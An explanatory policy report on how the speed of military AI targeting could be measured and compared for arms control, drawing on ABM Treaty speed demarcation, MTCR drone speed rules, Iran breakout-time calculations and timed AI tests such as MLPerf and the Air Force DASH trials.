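# Measuring and Comparing AI Speed Between States for Arms Control

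## What AI speed means for armed forces and for treaties

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search sensor data for targets, match weapons to them and draft plans. Much of its appeal is the time it saves. DefenseScoop reported that in March 2026, during the US war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, credited AI tools with turning "processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days into seconds". The Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy had already named "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" as a goal, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate* (Oliverio, 2026).

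A government watching a rival do this would naturally worry that its own forces will be slower. Rivals have sometimes dealt with such worries through arms control. For a treaty to take account of differences in AI speed, governments would have to measure the speed of each other's systems, compare the results fairly and agree on a rule that each could check. No agreement in force measures AI speed, and talks at the United Nations and between the United States and China have not yet changed that. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) want a multilateral treaty to include safeguards against a drift toward "warfare at AI speed", mainly by countering automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion too readily.

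AI speed is hard to compare between states partly because it depends on the whole force, not just its weapons. *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* (Watson, 2026) points out that analysts have traditionally judged lethality by traits such as range, accuracy, payload and rate of fire. A missile has roughly the same range whoever owns it, but how fast a force finds and hits a target depends on its software, its officers, its rules and how far away its aircraft are.

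### One kill chain, step by step

"Kill chain" is the military's name for the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, lists six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The "target" step includes planning the strike and getting approval for it. AI affects planning and approval very differently, so it is better to make them separate steps and to treat tracking as part of identification. The steps are then detect, identify, plan, approve, strike and assess.

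In 1991, Iraqi crews drove truck-mounted Scud missile launchers out of their shelters, fired and drove off in less time than US pilots needed to find the launchers (*Compressing the Kill Chain*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2003).

AI helps most visibly with detection. *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* (Task & Purpose) quotes Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command until 2019, as saying that his forces used to leave a lot of information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts. Software can go through all of it. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI targeting platform, now takes in more than 179 data feeds, according to Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, cited in GZERO Media (2026). Neither the software nor the existing feeds will help if no sensor is pointing at the shelter when the truck comes out.

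In the next stage, identification, the crew determines whether the truck is a launcher and exactly where it is. According to Manson, AI is speeding up this stage too. But confirming a target can mean diverting another aircraft or turning another sensor toward it, and if the sensors lose the truck, the crew may have to start over.

Planning mostly means combining data on which aircraft are near, what they carry, how much fuel they have, the weather, and what else the explosion would damage. Software suits this work well, and some of the time saved comes from joining systems together. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems for analysing data, and every hand-over between systems takes time. Shortly after the 1999 Kosovo air war, the US general Daniel Leaf took part in two training flights. British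 Harrier pilots working from spoken directions took about ten minutes to find their target, while F-16 pilots with a rudimentary data link took less than one. The pilots and aircraft differed, so this was not a controlled experiment, but better communications, without any AI, seem to have saved most of that time.

AI can do less to speed up target approval than other steps. In the Kosovo war, more than a dozen nations voted on possible targets, and approval took an average of 14 days per target. AI can give the approving officer a better file sooner, but it can't settle a disagreement between allies, and it has no authority unless a government gives it some.

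An aircraft or weapon then has to travel to the target. Leaf told Air & Space Forces Magazine that no data link will produce a nine-minute kill chain "if an airplane is 20 minutes away". The last step, assessment, requires new sensor data from the site and someone to interpret it, and the U.S. Air Force warns that this may lag behind the rest of the operation.

All this describes a strike on an unexpected target. Strikes that planners schedule in advance take much longer. The Air Force usually spends 72 to 96 hours developing each day's tasking order, with about five orders at different stages at any one time. It attributes those periods to the physical constraints of distance and having enough aircraft and crews ready. Faster image analysis alone does little to shorten that cycle.

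### Latency, throughput, tempo and end-to-end time

People who call a military AI system "fast" may mean that it has low latency, high throughput, or some other property. Latency is the time from an input to the resulting decision or action. Throughput is the number of tasks a system completes in a given time, however long each one takes.

Latency, the time a system takes to finish one task, and throughput, the number of tasks it finishes in a given period, can rank the same two systems differently. Suppose system A identifies an object in a photograph in two seconds but handles one photograph at a time, so it processes 1,800 an hour. System B takes a minute per photograph but works on 100 at once, so it processes 6,000 an hour. If the task is to identify a single incoming missile, A is 58 seconds faster. If 6,000 photographs are waiting, B finishes in an hour, while A needs three hours and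 twenty minutes. A treaty that compared the systems on only one of these measures would therefore rank them differently depending on which it used.

Published figures mix latency and throughput. C4ISRNET reported a latency: the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which did much of the early work with Maven, can complete what it calls a target pass in under one minute. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* gives a throughput, the goal of helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. That averages one every 3.6 seconds, but each decision could take a minute if about 17 were in progress at once. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) notes that a 20-person team with Maven accomplished what had required 2,000 people in 2003. This popular figure measures a saving in staff rather than latency or throughput, and by itself doesn't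 show how long any one target took.

Tempo is the rate at which a whole force conducts operations, such as the number of targets it strikes per day. US forces hit more than 2,000 targets in the first days of the Iran campaign, 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Tempo depends on aircraft, crews and bombs as well as software. Manson reports that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. If "processing" a target means something close to preparing it for a strike, the software could supply several times more targets than the force was hitting.

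End-to-end time is the total for all the steps in the chain, including human approval and physical movement. In the simplest case, where each step waits for the one before it,

T = C + H + P

where C is the time for processing information, H the time for human approval and P the time for things to move. (Crews can run some steps in parallel, so the real total is often shorter.) Say C is 30 minutes, H is 10 and P is 20, which makes an hour. AI then cuts C to one minute, and the total falls to 31 minutes, a big improvement. Now a rival with the same H and P builds software ten times faster again. Its C is six seconds and its total is 30 minutes and 6 seconds. The speed gap, meaning the difference between two states' times for the same task under the same conditions, is 54 seconds. A tenfold lead in software has bought very little.

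In a cyberattack almost nothing has to move, so P is close to zero. The totals are then 11 minutes and a little over 10, still nearly equal, because a person takes ten minutes to approve the attack in both cases. Without that approval, the totals are one minute and six seconds, so software that is ten times faster makes the whole operation ten times faster. Unrestricted speed, the speed a system could reach without human approval or built-in delays, therefore matters. A cautious rival will want to know it as well as the current speed, because H depends partly on policy, which governments can change by order. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that could give AI a larger role in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which is based on a Bloomberg report.

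H can also shrink while the rules stay the same. Cooper has insisted that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a US congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", since the person pressing it may lack the time or the information to challenge the machine's recommendation. An officer who approves every recommendation after two seconds adds very little time to the process.

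It isn't obvious when to start timing a military operation. *The Hour That Worked*, a 2026 guest commentary by Burak Oktenli for the London defence institute RUSI, looks at the US bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The aircraft dropped 14 very large bombs in roughly 25 minutes, but planners had settled which weapon to use, and how many, over the preceding years. Timing only the attack would show a very quick operation with hardly any human deliberation, because the deliberation took place long before take-off.

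### Weapon speed, decision speed and development speed

Public discussion tends to confuse three speeds. The first is the speed of a weapon in flight, which for hypersonic weapons is more than five times the speed of sound. The second is the speed of a decision, from the first information to the order to act. The third is the speed of AI development, or how quickly better systems replace old ones. *New Technologies & Strategic Stability* (Chyba, 2020) distinguishes them. It treats hypersonic weapons as a specific type of weapon, and discusses the loss of decision time in a crisis and the pace of technical advance under separate headings.

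The speed of weapons, the speed of AI development and the speed of decisions affect one another. A cruise missile flying at the speed of an airliner needs more than an hour to cover 1,000 kilometres, while a weapon at five times the speed of sound needs about ten minutes. The faster missile leaves the defender less time to decide, and the defender may turn to AI to make use of the time left. Rapid development also matters because a limit based on this year's systems may mean little by the time governments ratify it. But the three speeds pose quite different measurement problems. Radar can clock a missile but can't show how long a headquarters took to decide to launch it. Decision speed is the main subject here, and the other two are discussed where they affect it.

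### What a treaty measure needs

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) defines arms control roughly as agreements between states to control the development, production, fielding or use of weapons, or of particular features of weapons. This includes bans, numerical limits and rules on use. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, whom Chyba quotes, defined it more broadly as all military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, less violent or less expensive to prepare for.

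Verification is how the parties check that others are keeping an agreement. They may send inspectors, or rely on their own satellites and spies. With either method, the openness that reassures a rival can also reveal weaknesses, as CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) describes. This problem is especially serious for speed, because a state that proves how slowly its air defences react also reveals to an attacker how much time there is to beat them.

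Such agreements between nuclear powers usually aim for strategic stability. The term has no single accepted definition, as Chyba says, but it essentially means that no state feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. Many analysts fear that faster AI will add to that pressure, though *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility that leaders who see the risks will become more careful about where they use AI.

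A measure of AI speed would be useful in a treaty only if it passed four tests:

1. The parties agree on what it means.
2. Each party can observe it in the other.
3. It has a real link to the danger they want to reduce.
4. A state can't quickly reverse its compliance.

Arms agreements have failed before because their definitions were too loose. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of poison gas. Before the First World War, states had banned only gas delivered by projectiles, so Germany could release chlorine from canisters at Ypres without breaking the letter of the rule. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, starts from the fact that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Parties to a treaty on AI speed would at least agree on the length of a second, but they would still have to decide which task to time, under what conditions,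 and when the clock starts and stops.

Observation is probably the hardest of the four for AI. A weapon with sophisticated software can look just like one without it. Chyba contrasts this with missile defence, where a state has to run tests that its rivals can watch. A government's advances in AI may stay hidden until it uses them, and perhaps even after that.

Negotiators have often limited a proxy that is easier to observe than the thing they care about. Several Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile, whatever the warhead, because a ban on only nuclear-armed missiles would have been harder to verify. A proxy works as long as it tracks the danger, and it is unclear whether speed does. On the first day of the Iran campaign, a US missile hit a school in Minab and killed at least 156 people, most of them children. According to Oktenli, preliminary findings from the US military's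 investigation point to targeting data that was roughly nine years out of date. Oktenli argues that the compressed targeting cycle removed the point at which someone would have checked the data, but accepts that such mistakes are much older than AI. He may well be right about the cause, but the measured speed of the targeting cycle would have been the same if the building had still been part of a military compound.

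The remaining problem is that a state could quickly reverse its compliance. A state that wants to break a limit on missiles has to build missiles, which takes time and may attract attention. With AI, as Lamberth and Scharre point out, it could update the software after the inspectors leave. They suggest devices that monitor the software continuously, or chips that fix the permitted behaviour in hardware. Continuous monitoring would need further technical advances, however, and could raise a false alarm if a state made an innocent update just before a conflict. A limit on speed looks especially vulnerable to reversal, because a government could build a thirty-second pause into its targeting software, pass every inspection for ten years, and delete the pause when a war begins.

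## Speed limits in earlier arms agreements

Governments have included speeds and rates in arms agreements and export rules before, but never for software. Those rules covered how fast a missile or drone flies and how quickly a hall of centrifuges enriches uranium, which are much easier to measure than the speed of a military decision. Governments still argued for years about what to measure and how, and the longest argument was about missile defence.

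### Missile defence, 1993 to 1997

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territories against each other's long-range nuclear missiles. The thinking was that a country safe from retaliation might be more willing to strike first. The two sides could still build defences against aircraft and shorter-range "theatre" missiles, provided they did not give these systems "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles" or test them "in an ABM mode". But the treaty did not define a strategic ballistic missile or an ABM mode, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, a briefing for US lawmakers.

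This became a serious problem after the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq's Scud attacks persuaded the United States to build better theatre defences. The most advanced was the Army's Theater High Altitude Area Defense, or THAAD. A Pentagon review in 1993 concluded that testing THAAD would break the treaty as officials then understood it, according to *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (Podvig, 2000). The Clinton administration wanted to keep both the treaty and THAAD, so in November 1993 it asked Russia to agree on a dividing line. The talks took place in the Standing Consultative Commission, which handled questions about the treaty.

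The United States proposed that a missile defence would count as strategic only if its owner had tested it against a target missile flying faster than 5 km/s. China's CSS-2, one of the longest-range theatre missiles, reportedly peaked at about 5 km/s, while modern strategic missiles reached at least 7 km/s. Under this limit, the United States could therefore test against the fastest theatre missiles and still leave a gap of 2 km/s between the limit and the speed of strategic missiles. The proposal did not limit the speed of the defence's own interceptor missiles.

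Russia replied early in 1994 that it wanted to lower the target speed to 3 km/s and restrict any interceptor that itself flew faster than 3 km/s. A faster interceptor can cover more distance in the time available, so it can defend a larger area. Russia also asked for limits on radars and on how many systems each side deployed and where.

The two proposals would have had very different effects on US programmes. THAAD's interceptor reportedly flew at about 2.8 km/s, just under Russia's limit on interceptor speed. Two designs the Navy was considering would have exceeded that limit, one at 4 to 4.5 km/s and the other at 4.3 to 4.8 km/s. So would the Air Force's plan to shoot missiles down from aircraft shortly after launch. The US rule would have allowed all of these unless they were tested against targets faster than it permitted. Russia's lower limit on target speed looks even more restrictive,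 because THAAD was meant to stop missiles with ranges of up to 3,000 km, which travel at up to about 5 km/s. A strict 3 km/s limit on targets would therefore probably have ruled out THAAD as well.

In 1994 the United States offered to accept a speed limit of 3 km/s for land-based interceptors and the Navy's low-altitude ones. In exchange it wanted permission to test faster Navy interceptors up to six times a year, and a separate limit of 5.5 km/s for interceptors launched from aircraft. The two sides couldn't agree on the figures. Republicans then took control of Congress and objected to the whole negotiation, and the administration went back to limiting only the target.

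In January 1995 the United States also declared, without Russia's agreement, that THAAD complied with the treaty after all. The first test flight followed in April. Podvig argues that because Russia had joined the talks, it could not file a formal complaint and could only accuse the Americans of "ungentlemanly behavior".

The negotiators made progress once they stopped treating 3 km/s as a limit. In June 1995 the United States suggested using it to sort systems into two groups. Slower systems would automatically be legal if their owners kept to the limits on test targets, and each country would judge its own faster systems. Russia liked the first rule but rejected the second. By the following summer the negotiators had finished a text on slower systems and set a signing ceremony for 31 October 1996. The ceremony was cancelled at the last moment because Russia refused to sign until there was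 also a text on faster systems. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin settled the main points in Helsinki in March 1997, and the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed the agreements that September.

### How the negotiators defined speed

Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997), a theatre defence complied with the treaty if its tests met three conditions:

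1. The interceptor never flew faster than 3 km/s.
2. The target missile never flew faster than 5 km/s.
3. The target missile had a range of no more than 3,500 km.

The Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) dealt with interceptors faster than 3 km/s. It applied the same two limits to their targets and banned space-based interceptors, but did not limit the speed of the others. Some American critics mistook 3 km/s for a speed limit. Interceptors faster than that were not cleared automatically, so the state that owned them had to decide whether they complied with the 1972 treaty. According to the State Department's *Fact Sheet on Second Agreed Statement on ABM Treaty* (1997), that decision remained "the national responsibility of each Party". The United States had already cleared the Navy's faster system.

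Both speed limits applied "over any part" of the flight. A missile's speed changes throughout its flight. An interceptor is usually fastest when its motor burns out, and a ballistic missile slows as it climbs and speeds up again as it falls. Without those words, a government could have reported an average speed or the speed at interception.

The parties also had to specify what the speed was relative to, and they chose a frame of reference centred on the Earth and rotating with it. In a non-rotating frame, the ground at the equator moves east at about 0.46 km/s. Much of that speed would be added to the speed of a missile fired eastward, so THAAD's 2.8 km/s could have exceeded 3 km/s. In the rotating frame, the direction of launch doesn't affect the measured speed.

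They also agreed to treat every space-based interceptor as faster than 3 km/s, whatever its real speed. A satellite in low orbit already travels at more than 7 km/s, so most such weapons would have exceeded 3 km/s anyway, but the rule avoided disputes over whether to count only the speed an interceptor gained after leaving its satellite. Once a party had tested a missile against a ballistic target, even a single time, the missile counted as an interceptor in all its launches. This prevented a party from flying it faster without a target and claiming that the flight didn't count.

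The parties dealt with the fastest systems more loosely. Each declared that it had no plans for land-based or air-based interceptors faster than 5.5 km/s, or sea-based ones faster than 4.5 km/s. They would update these declarations every year and could change their plans at any time. The Navy's interceptor would reportedly fly at just under 4.5 km/s, much as THAAD flew at just under 3 km/s. The United States seems to have accepted these thresholds because its own programmes fitted beneath them.

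### Demonstrated and theoretical capability

The numbers reflected a disagreement about what it means for a weapon to have a capability. The United States wanted to judge a defence by what it had done in tests, while Russia wanted to judge it by what it could do, even if that had not been tested.

Payne, Blagovolin and colleagues (1994) gave the fullest defence of the US position in *Proliferation, Potential TMD Roles, Demarcation and ABM Treaty Compatibility*, a study for the Pentagon's missile defence organisation. The ABM Treaty had no inspections, so each side monitored the other from outside, using satellites and other "national technical means". A satellite can observe a missile test, but it can't check a computer simulation of how well an interceptor would do against a target it has never been tested on. Payne and colleagues argued that if capability depended on simulations, the United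 States would be bound by its own results and have no way to verify Russia's.

They could also point to a precedent. The United States had not counted some Soviet anti-aircraft missiles as strategic defences, although US officials had long recognised that these missiles might be able to stop strategic missiles if other equipment supported them. In 1978 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance explained that the United States hadn't observed the kind of tests it would need to count one of these missiles as a strategic defence.

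Russia answered that an interceptor might work against a strategic missile even if no one had tested it against one. In a nuclear war, Moscow could take little reassurance from the lack of American THAAD tests against 7 km/s targets. Some American arms control specialists agreed, arguing that an interceptor able to hit a 5 km/s missile would get gradually worse against faster ones rather than suddenly fail at the limit.

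Self-interest played a part in this, because the United States had the ambitious theatre defence programmes and a rule based on tests did not restrict them. In the original negotiations, the roles had been reversed. *Twixt Scilla and Charybdis* (Faggioli, 1996), a US Army War College paper that supports the American position, recounts how the United States tried to stop the Soviets from upgrading their anti-aircraft missiles. The Soviets resisted precise limits, and one Soviet participant remarked that even an automatic rifle could shoot down an aeroplane once in a great while.

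In a head-on meeting, an interceptor flying at 2.7 km/s approaches a 5 km/s target at 7.7 km/s and a 7 km/s target at 9.7 km/s, about 26% faster. *THAAD-Like High Altitude Theater Missile Defense* (He and Qiu, 2003) simulated the last stage of such an interception, in which the interceptor's sensor finds the warhead and small thrusters steer into its path. The simulated interceptor was nearly as likely to destroy a strategic target as a theatre one. The paper concluded that this closing speed alone couldn't separate theatre from strategic defence.

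One reason for caution is that THAAD's exact design was secret, so He and Qiu had to make educated guesses about it. Another is their finding that decoys or radar jamming might defeat the interceptor. Payne and colleagues had emphasized such countermeasures, and they objected to maps of the area THAAD could supposedly defend because the maps assumed one interceptor system facing one warhead in good conditions. That is a fair objection to the claim that THAAD could protect the United States from a full Russian attack, but it does little to show that 5 km/s was a meaningful boundary.

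Russia seems to have been broadly right about the weapon, and the United States was right that nobody could check a limit on theoretical capability. The parties never really resolved this. They agreed that theatre defences must not pose a "realistic threat" to the other side's strategic forces, a phrase Clinton and Yeltsin had settled on in May 1995. Critics complained that the phrase weakened the treaty. The 1972 text had prohibited giving even one interceptor the ability to stop one strategic missile, whereas a "realistic threat" could be judged by comparing whole arsenals.

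The agreements never took effect. Russia ratified them in May 2000, but the White House never sent them to the Senate, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, which made the agreements moot. The Bush administration then stopped distinguishing between theatre and strategic defence, and He and Qiu report that it planned to use the Navy's faster system against strategic missiles. The Pentagon had found this system compliant in April 1995. The later plan made Russia's worry about untested potential look more plausible, though it doesn't show that anyone had such a plan in 1995.

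### The 800 km/h line for drones

A single government can also set a speed threshold on its own. The Missile Technology Control Regime is a voluntary arrangement among 35 countries to limit exports of missiles and drones that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Its strictest category, Category I, covers systems that can carry 500 kg for at least 300 km. Members are expected to refuse these exports by default. Because the category is based on payload and range, a large, slow surveillance drone can fall into the same category as a cruise missile.

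The United States began pressing for a change to the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2017, partly because its drone makers were losing sales to competitors in countries outside it. In 2018 it proposed easier treatment for drones below a certain maximum speed. The regime's rules had no method for determining a drone's speed, so the proposal had to include one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). The other members didn't reach consensus, even after a revised proposal in October 2019. In July 2020 the United States acted alone, deciding to consider exports of Category I drones case by case if they couldn't fly faster than 800 km/h.

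The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Change to the License Review Policy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) formally words the limit as "a maximum true airspeed of less than 800 km/hr". True airspeed is speed relative to the surrounding air, so a drone flying at 780 km/h with a 100 km/h tailwind still qualifies, although it passes over the ground at 880 km/h. The missile negotiators had measured speed relative to the Earth, which makes sense for something that spends much of its flight above most of the atmosphere, whereas an aircraft's ground speed depends on the wind.

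"Maximum" refers to what the drone can do, which is closer to the Russian position on missile defence than to the American one. But an exporting government can ask its own manufacturer for the design data, rather than having to work out the top speed of a rival's secret weapon by satellite.

It is less clear whether 800 km/h marked a real difference in danger. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses such exports for the US Commerce Department, wanted to keep tight controls on cruise missiles, hypersonic vehicles and advanced combat drones. Faster vehicles are widely thought to be better at delivering weapons of mass destruction, but the Congressional Research Service calls the speed rule's likely effect on proliferation unclear. Some observers worry about drones spreading chemical or biological agents, which slow drones could also do. The United States seems to have accepted that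 speed alone wasn't a sufficient test, since it kept the presumption of refusal for any drone, however slow, that a buyer meant to use to deliver weapons of mass destruction.

The Biden administration left the policy in place. In September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports case by case, much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. The United States had set the speed threshold unilaterally and did not need its partners' agreement to change course. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, cites a US official who hoped to make the country "the premier drone provider" ahead of Turkey and China. Reuters reported that the change could allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 drones to Saudi Arabia. The MQ-9 is a propeller aircraft that flies well below 800 km/h, so it already qualified for the more lenient treatment.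 For sales that the State Department handles, speed no longer seems to determine which kind of review a drone gets.

### Breakout time in the Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers dealt partly with how fast Iran could produce weapon-grade uranium. Breakout time is how long Iran would need to make enough for one bomb, usually put at 25 kg, if it decided to rush. Turning the uranium into a working weapon would take longer. US Secretary of State John Kerry aimed to lengthen breakout time from "about two months" to "a minimum of a year", according to *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), a critical commentary published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute during the talks.

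The basic calculation is short. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, and a bomb needs around 90%. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU), which depend on how much material the machines process and how far they enrich it. If *W* is the work needed for one bomb, *N* is the number of centrifuges and *s* is the work each does in a year, then

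breakout time in years = *W* / (*N* × *s*)

The Washington Institute puts *W* at about 5,000 SWU, starting from natural uranium. The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* puts the output of each at about 1 SWU a year. Dividing 5,000 by 5,060 gives 0.99 years, or just under twelve months, which is roughly the figure US officials announced.

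Other reasonable inputs give quite different answers:

| Centrifuges | Output of each (SWU a year) | Time to do 5,000 SWU |
|---|---|---|
| 5,060 (allowed to enrich) | 1.0 | 11.9 months |
| 5,060 | 0.9 | 13.2 months |
| 5,060 | 0.66 | 18.0 months |
| 6,104 (allowed to be installed) | 1.0 | 9.8 months |
| 9,000 (running before the deal) | 1.0 | 6.7 months |
| 5,060 of a newer type | 4.0 | 3.0 months |

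The United States and Iran disagreed about the output of an IR-1 centrifuge. The Washington Institute relays an estimate that the United States used 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year, while Iran used 0.66. For the same 5,060 centrifuges, Iran's figure lengthens the estimated breakout time from about a year to a year and a half. The lower figure suited Iran because it made its centrifuges look less threatening.

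The estimate also depended on which machines were counted. Before the deal, Iran had about 9,000 IR-1s running and another 9,000 idle. Counting all 18,000 cuts the estimate from 6.7 months to 3.3. The running machines correspond to demonstrated capability in the missile defence argument, and the idle ones to theoretical capability. The deal narrowed the difference between the two counts by limiting Iran to 6,104 installed IR-1s, including the 5,060 that could enrich, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*.

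The starting material can make an even bigger difference, because most of the work goes into the first few per cent of enrichment. The Washington Institute estimated that 9,000 centrifuges would need six to seven months with natural uranium but only three with uranium already enriched to 3.5%. For 5,060 machines, the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* lists a breakout time of one year in one scenario and 2.9 months in another. The shorter time corresponds to only about 1,200 SWU, which is roughly consistent with Iran starting with plenty of low-enriched uranium. The deal therefore also capped Iran's stock at 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to 3.67%. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* describes this as far too little for a weapon. It would still have given Iran a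 small head start, which the simple formula leaves out but the official twelve-month figure took into account, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?*

Newer centrifuges do 3 to 5 SWU a year, so limiting the number of machines would have done little to limit enrichment capacity without a limit on their type. The restriction to IR-1s was temporary, and outside estimates depended on what Iran would install afterwards. In August 2015 the Institute for Science and International Security (2016) estimated a breakout time of six months in the deal's thirteenth year. A year later, after seeing Iran's confidential plan for newer centrifuges, it lowered the estimate to four months. Even estimates of current breakout time had a wide margin. As Iran's enrichment and stockpile grew again, *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched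 Uranium Stocks* (Albright and Burkhard, 2020) put breakout time in late February 2020 at 3.8 months, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited the country's centrifuges, its stock of enriched uranium and its level of enrichment, all of which inspectors could check. It didn't require Iran to stay a year away from having enough uranium for a bomb, and each government could estimate that time for itself. This was probably wise, because Iran and the United States could disagree about the output of an IR-1 centrifuge and still agree on how many were running.

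### Why AI speed would be harder

Missile speed can be measured in kilometres per second, and inspectors can count centrifuges. Parties to earlier agreements still had to argue about which flights counted, whether an idle centrifuge was a threat, and what a weapon could do beyond what had been observed. A treaty on AI speed would raise the same disputes and would also lack a simple physical quantity to measure, since the same targeting system might take two seconds with one clear image and two minutes with a hundred poor ones.

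Demonstrated capability would be an even weaker guide to AI speed. An inspection might show only how fast a system runs when an officer approves each strike, and a rival would also want to know how fast it runs without that approval. Russia could have watched any test of THAAD against a faster target, but a government could run its targeting software without the officer where no rival could see, inside a closed building.

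The Iran deal's approach of limiting the equipment behind a rate looks more promising. The equivalent for AI is a limit on computing capacity, provided that enough chips are as easy to find as centrifuges and that the number of chips is a good enough guide to how fast a force can act. Other governments could also use breakout time to estimate how long they would have to respond if Iran broke the deal, a purpose that a speed limit alone would not serve.

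## Timing AI systems in controlled tests

The most direct way to find out how fast an AI system works is to give it a task and time it. Chip companies do this routinely, and in 2025 the US Air Force ran trials that timed AI tools alongside its own officers. One general said afterwards that AI wrote attack plans about 400 times faster than people. The usefulness of such a figure depends on how the organisers set up the test.

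### How a timed test works

The organisers of a test first define the task precisely. "Plan an air strike" is too vague, because one team might list a few aircraft while another works out the fuel and the routes. Then they decide when timing starts and stops. It could start when a target appears on a sensor or when an officer asks for a plan, and stop when the first draft is ready or when someone accepts a plan. Every team also needs the same data and comparable staff, and a plan should count only if it meets an agreed standard.

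MLPerf is the best-developed set of speed tests for AI. An industry group, MLCommons, runs the tests so that buyers can compare chips and software. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes the first version, in which each test fixed a model, a data set and an accuracy target, usually 99% of the original model's accuracy. The target was necessary because a system can often gain speed by being slightly less accurate. A difference of a few percentage points in accuracy can change the amount of computing by a factor of five to ten.

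MLPerf also controls how the work arrives. One test gives the system a single item at a time and measures latency. Another gives it at least 24,576 items together and measures throughput. A third sends requests at random times, like visitors to a website, and measures how many the system can handle per second while still answering nearly all of them on time. Random arrivals are probably closest to what a headquarters faces during an attack.

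An average can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose a system takes five seconds on 99 targets out of 100 and ten minutes on the other one. Its average is 11 seconds, but a commander with a missile two minutes away could lose a ship if that target is the slow one. MLPerf therefore measures the slow end of the distribution. In one current test of a language model, MLCommons (2026) requires the answer to begin within two seconds for 99% of requests. In *MLPerf Automotive*, Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues (2025) measure safety-critical systems in cars by the time within which 99.9% of runs finish. They chose 99.9% partly because, although it requires many more runs, a test would still take about a day rather than weeks.

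Rare slow cases are easy to miss in a short trial. If one case in 100 is very slow, a trial with 20 cases has an 82% chance of including no slow cases (0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times). For a 95% chance of catching at least one, the organisers need about 300 cases. Software might finish these in an afternoon, but a crew of officers taking 19 minutes per case would need 95 hours.

Timing people for comparison with an AI takes a lot of work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions and tools as the AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks testers to disclose how they recruited people, how long they allowed them, how uncertain the result is and how the human test differed from the AI's. The software-engineering study *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used more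 than 800 timed human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, so even a baseline set by skilled professionals includes many failures.

### The DASH trials

The Air Force trials, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), are two-week events at an unclassified office in Las Vegas. The Air Force has divided command and control into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. Thirteen of them belong to battle management, the job of directing aircraft and weapons during a fight. Each 2025 trial covered one of those 13.

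In the Air Force's DASH trials, battle managers first work through a simulated scenario with their usual tools, which gives a baseline. Programmers watch them and spend two weeks writing software to help, testing it in further scenarios as they go. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that the average decision time fell seven-fold with the new tools in the first trial, in April 2025. The later scenarios were "similar but not identical" to the first. Because the unaided run always came first, part of the gain may have come from the practice the battle managers had before they got the software.

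Six companies and a team of military programmers took part in DASH 2, a July 2025 experiment in choosing the best available weapon for a given target. The software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people did, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read the options for a single target. The tools ranked their suggestions, so the officer could read only the top few, but the other 290 or so would then add very little.

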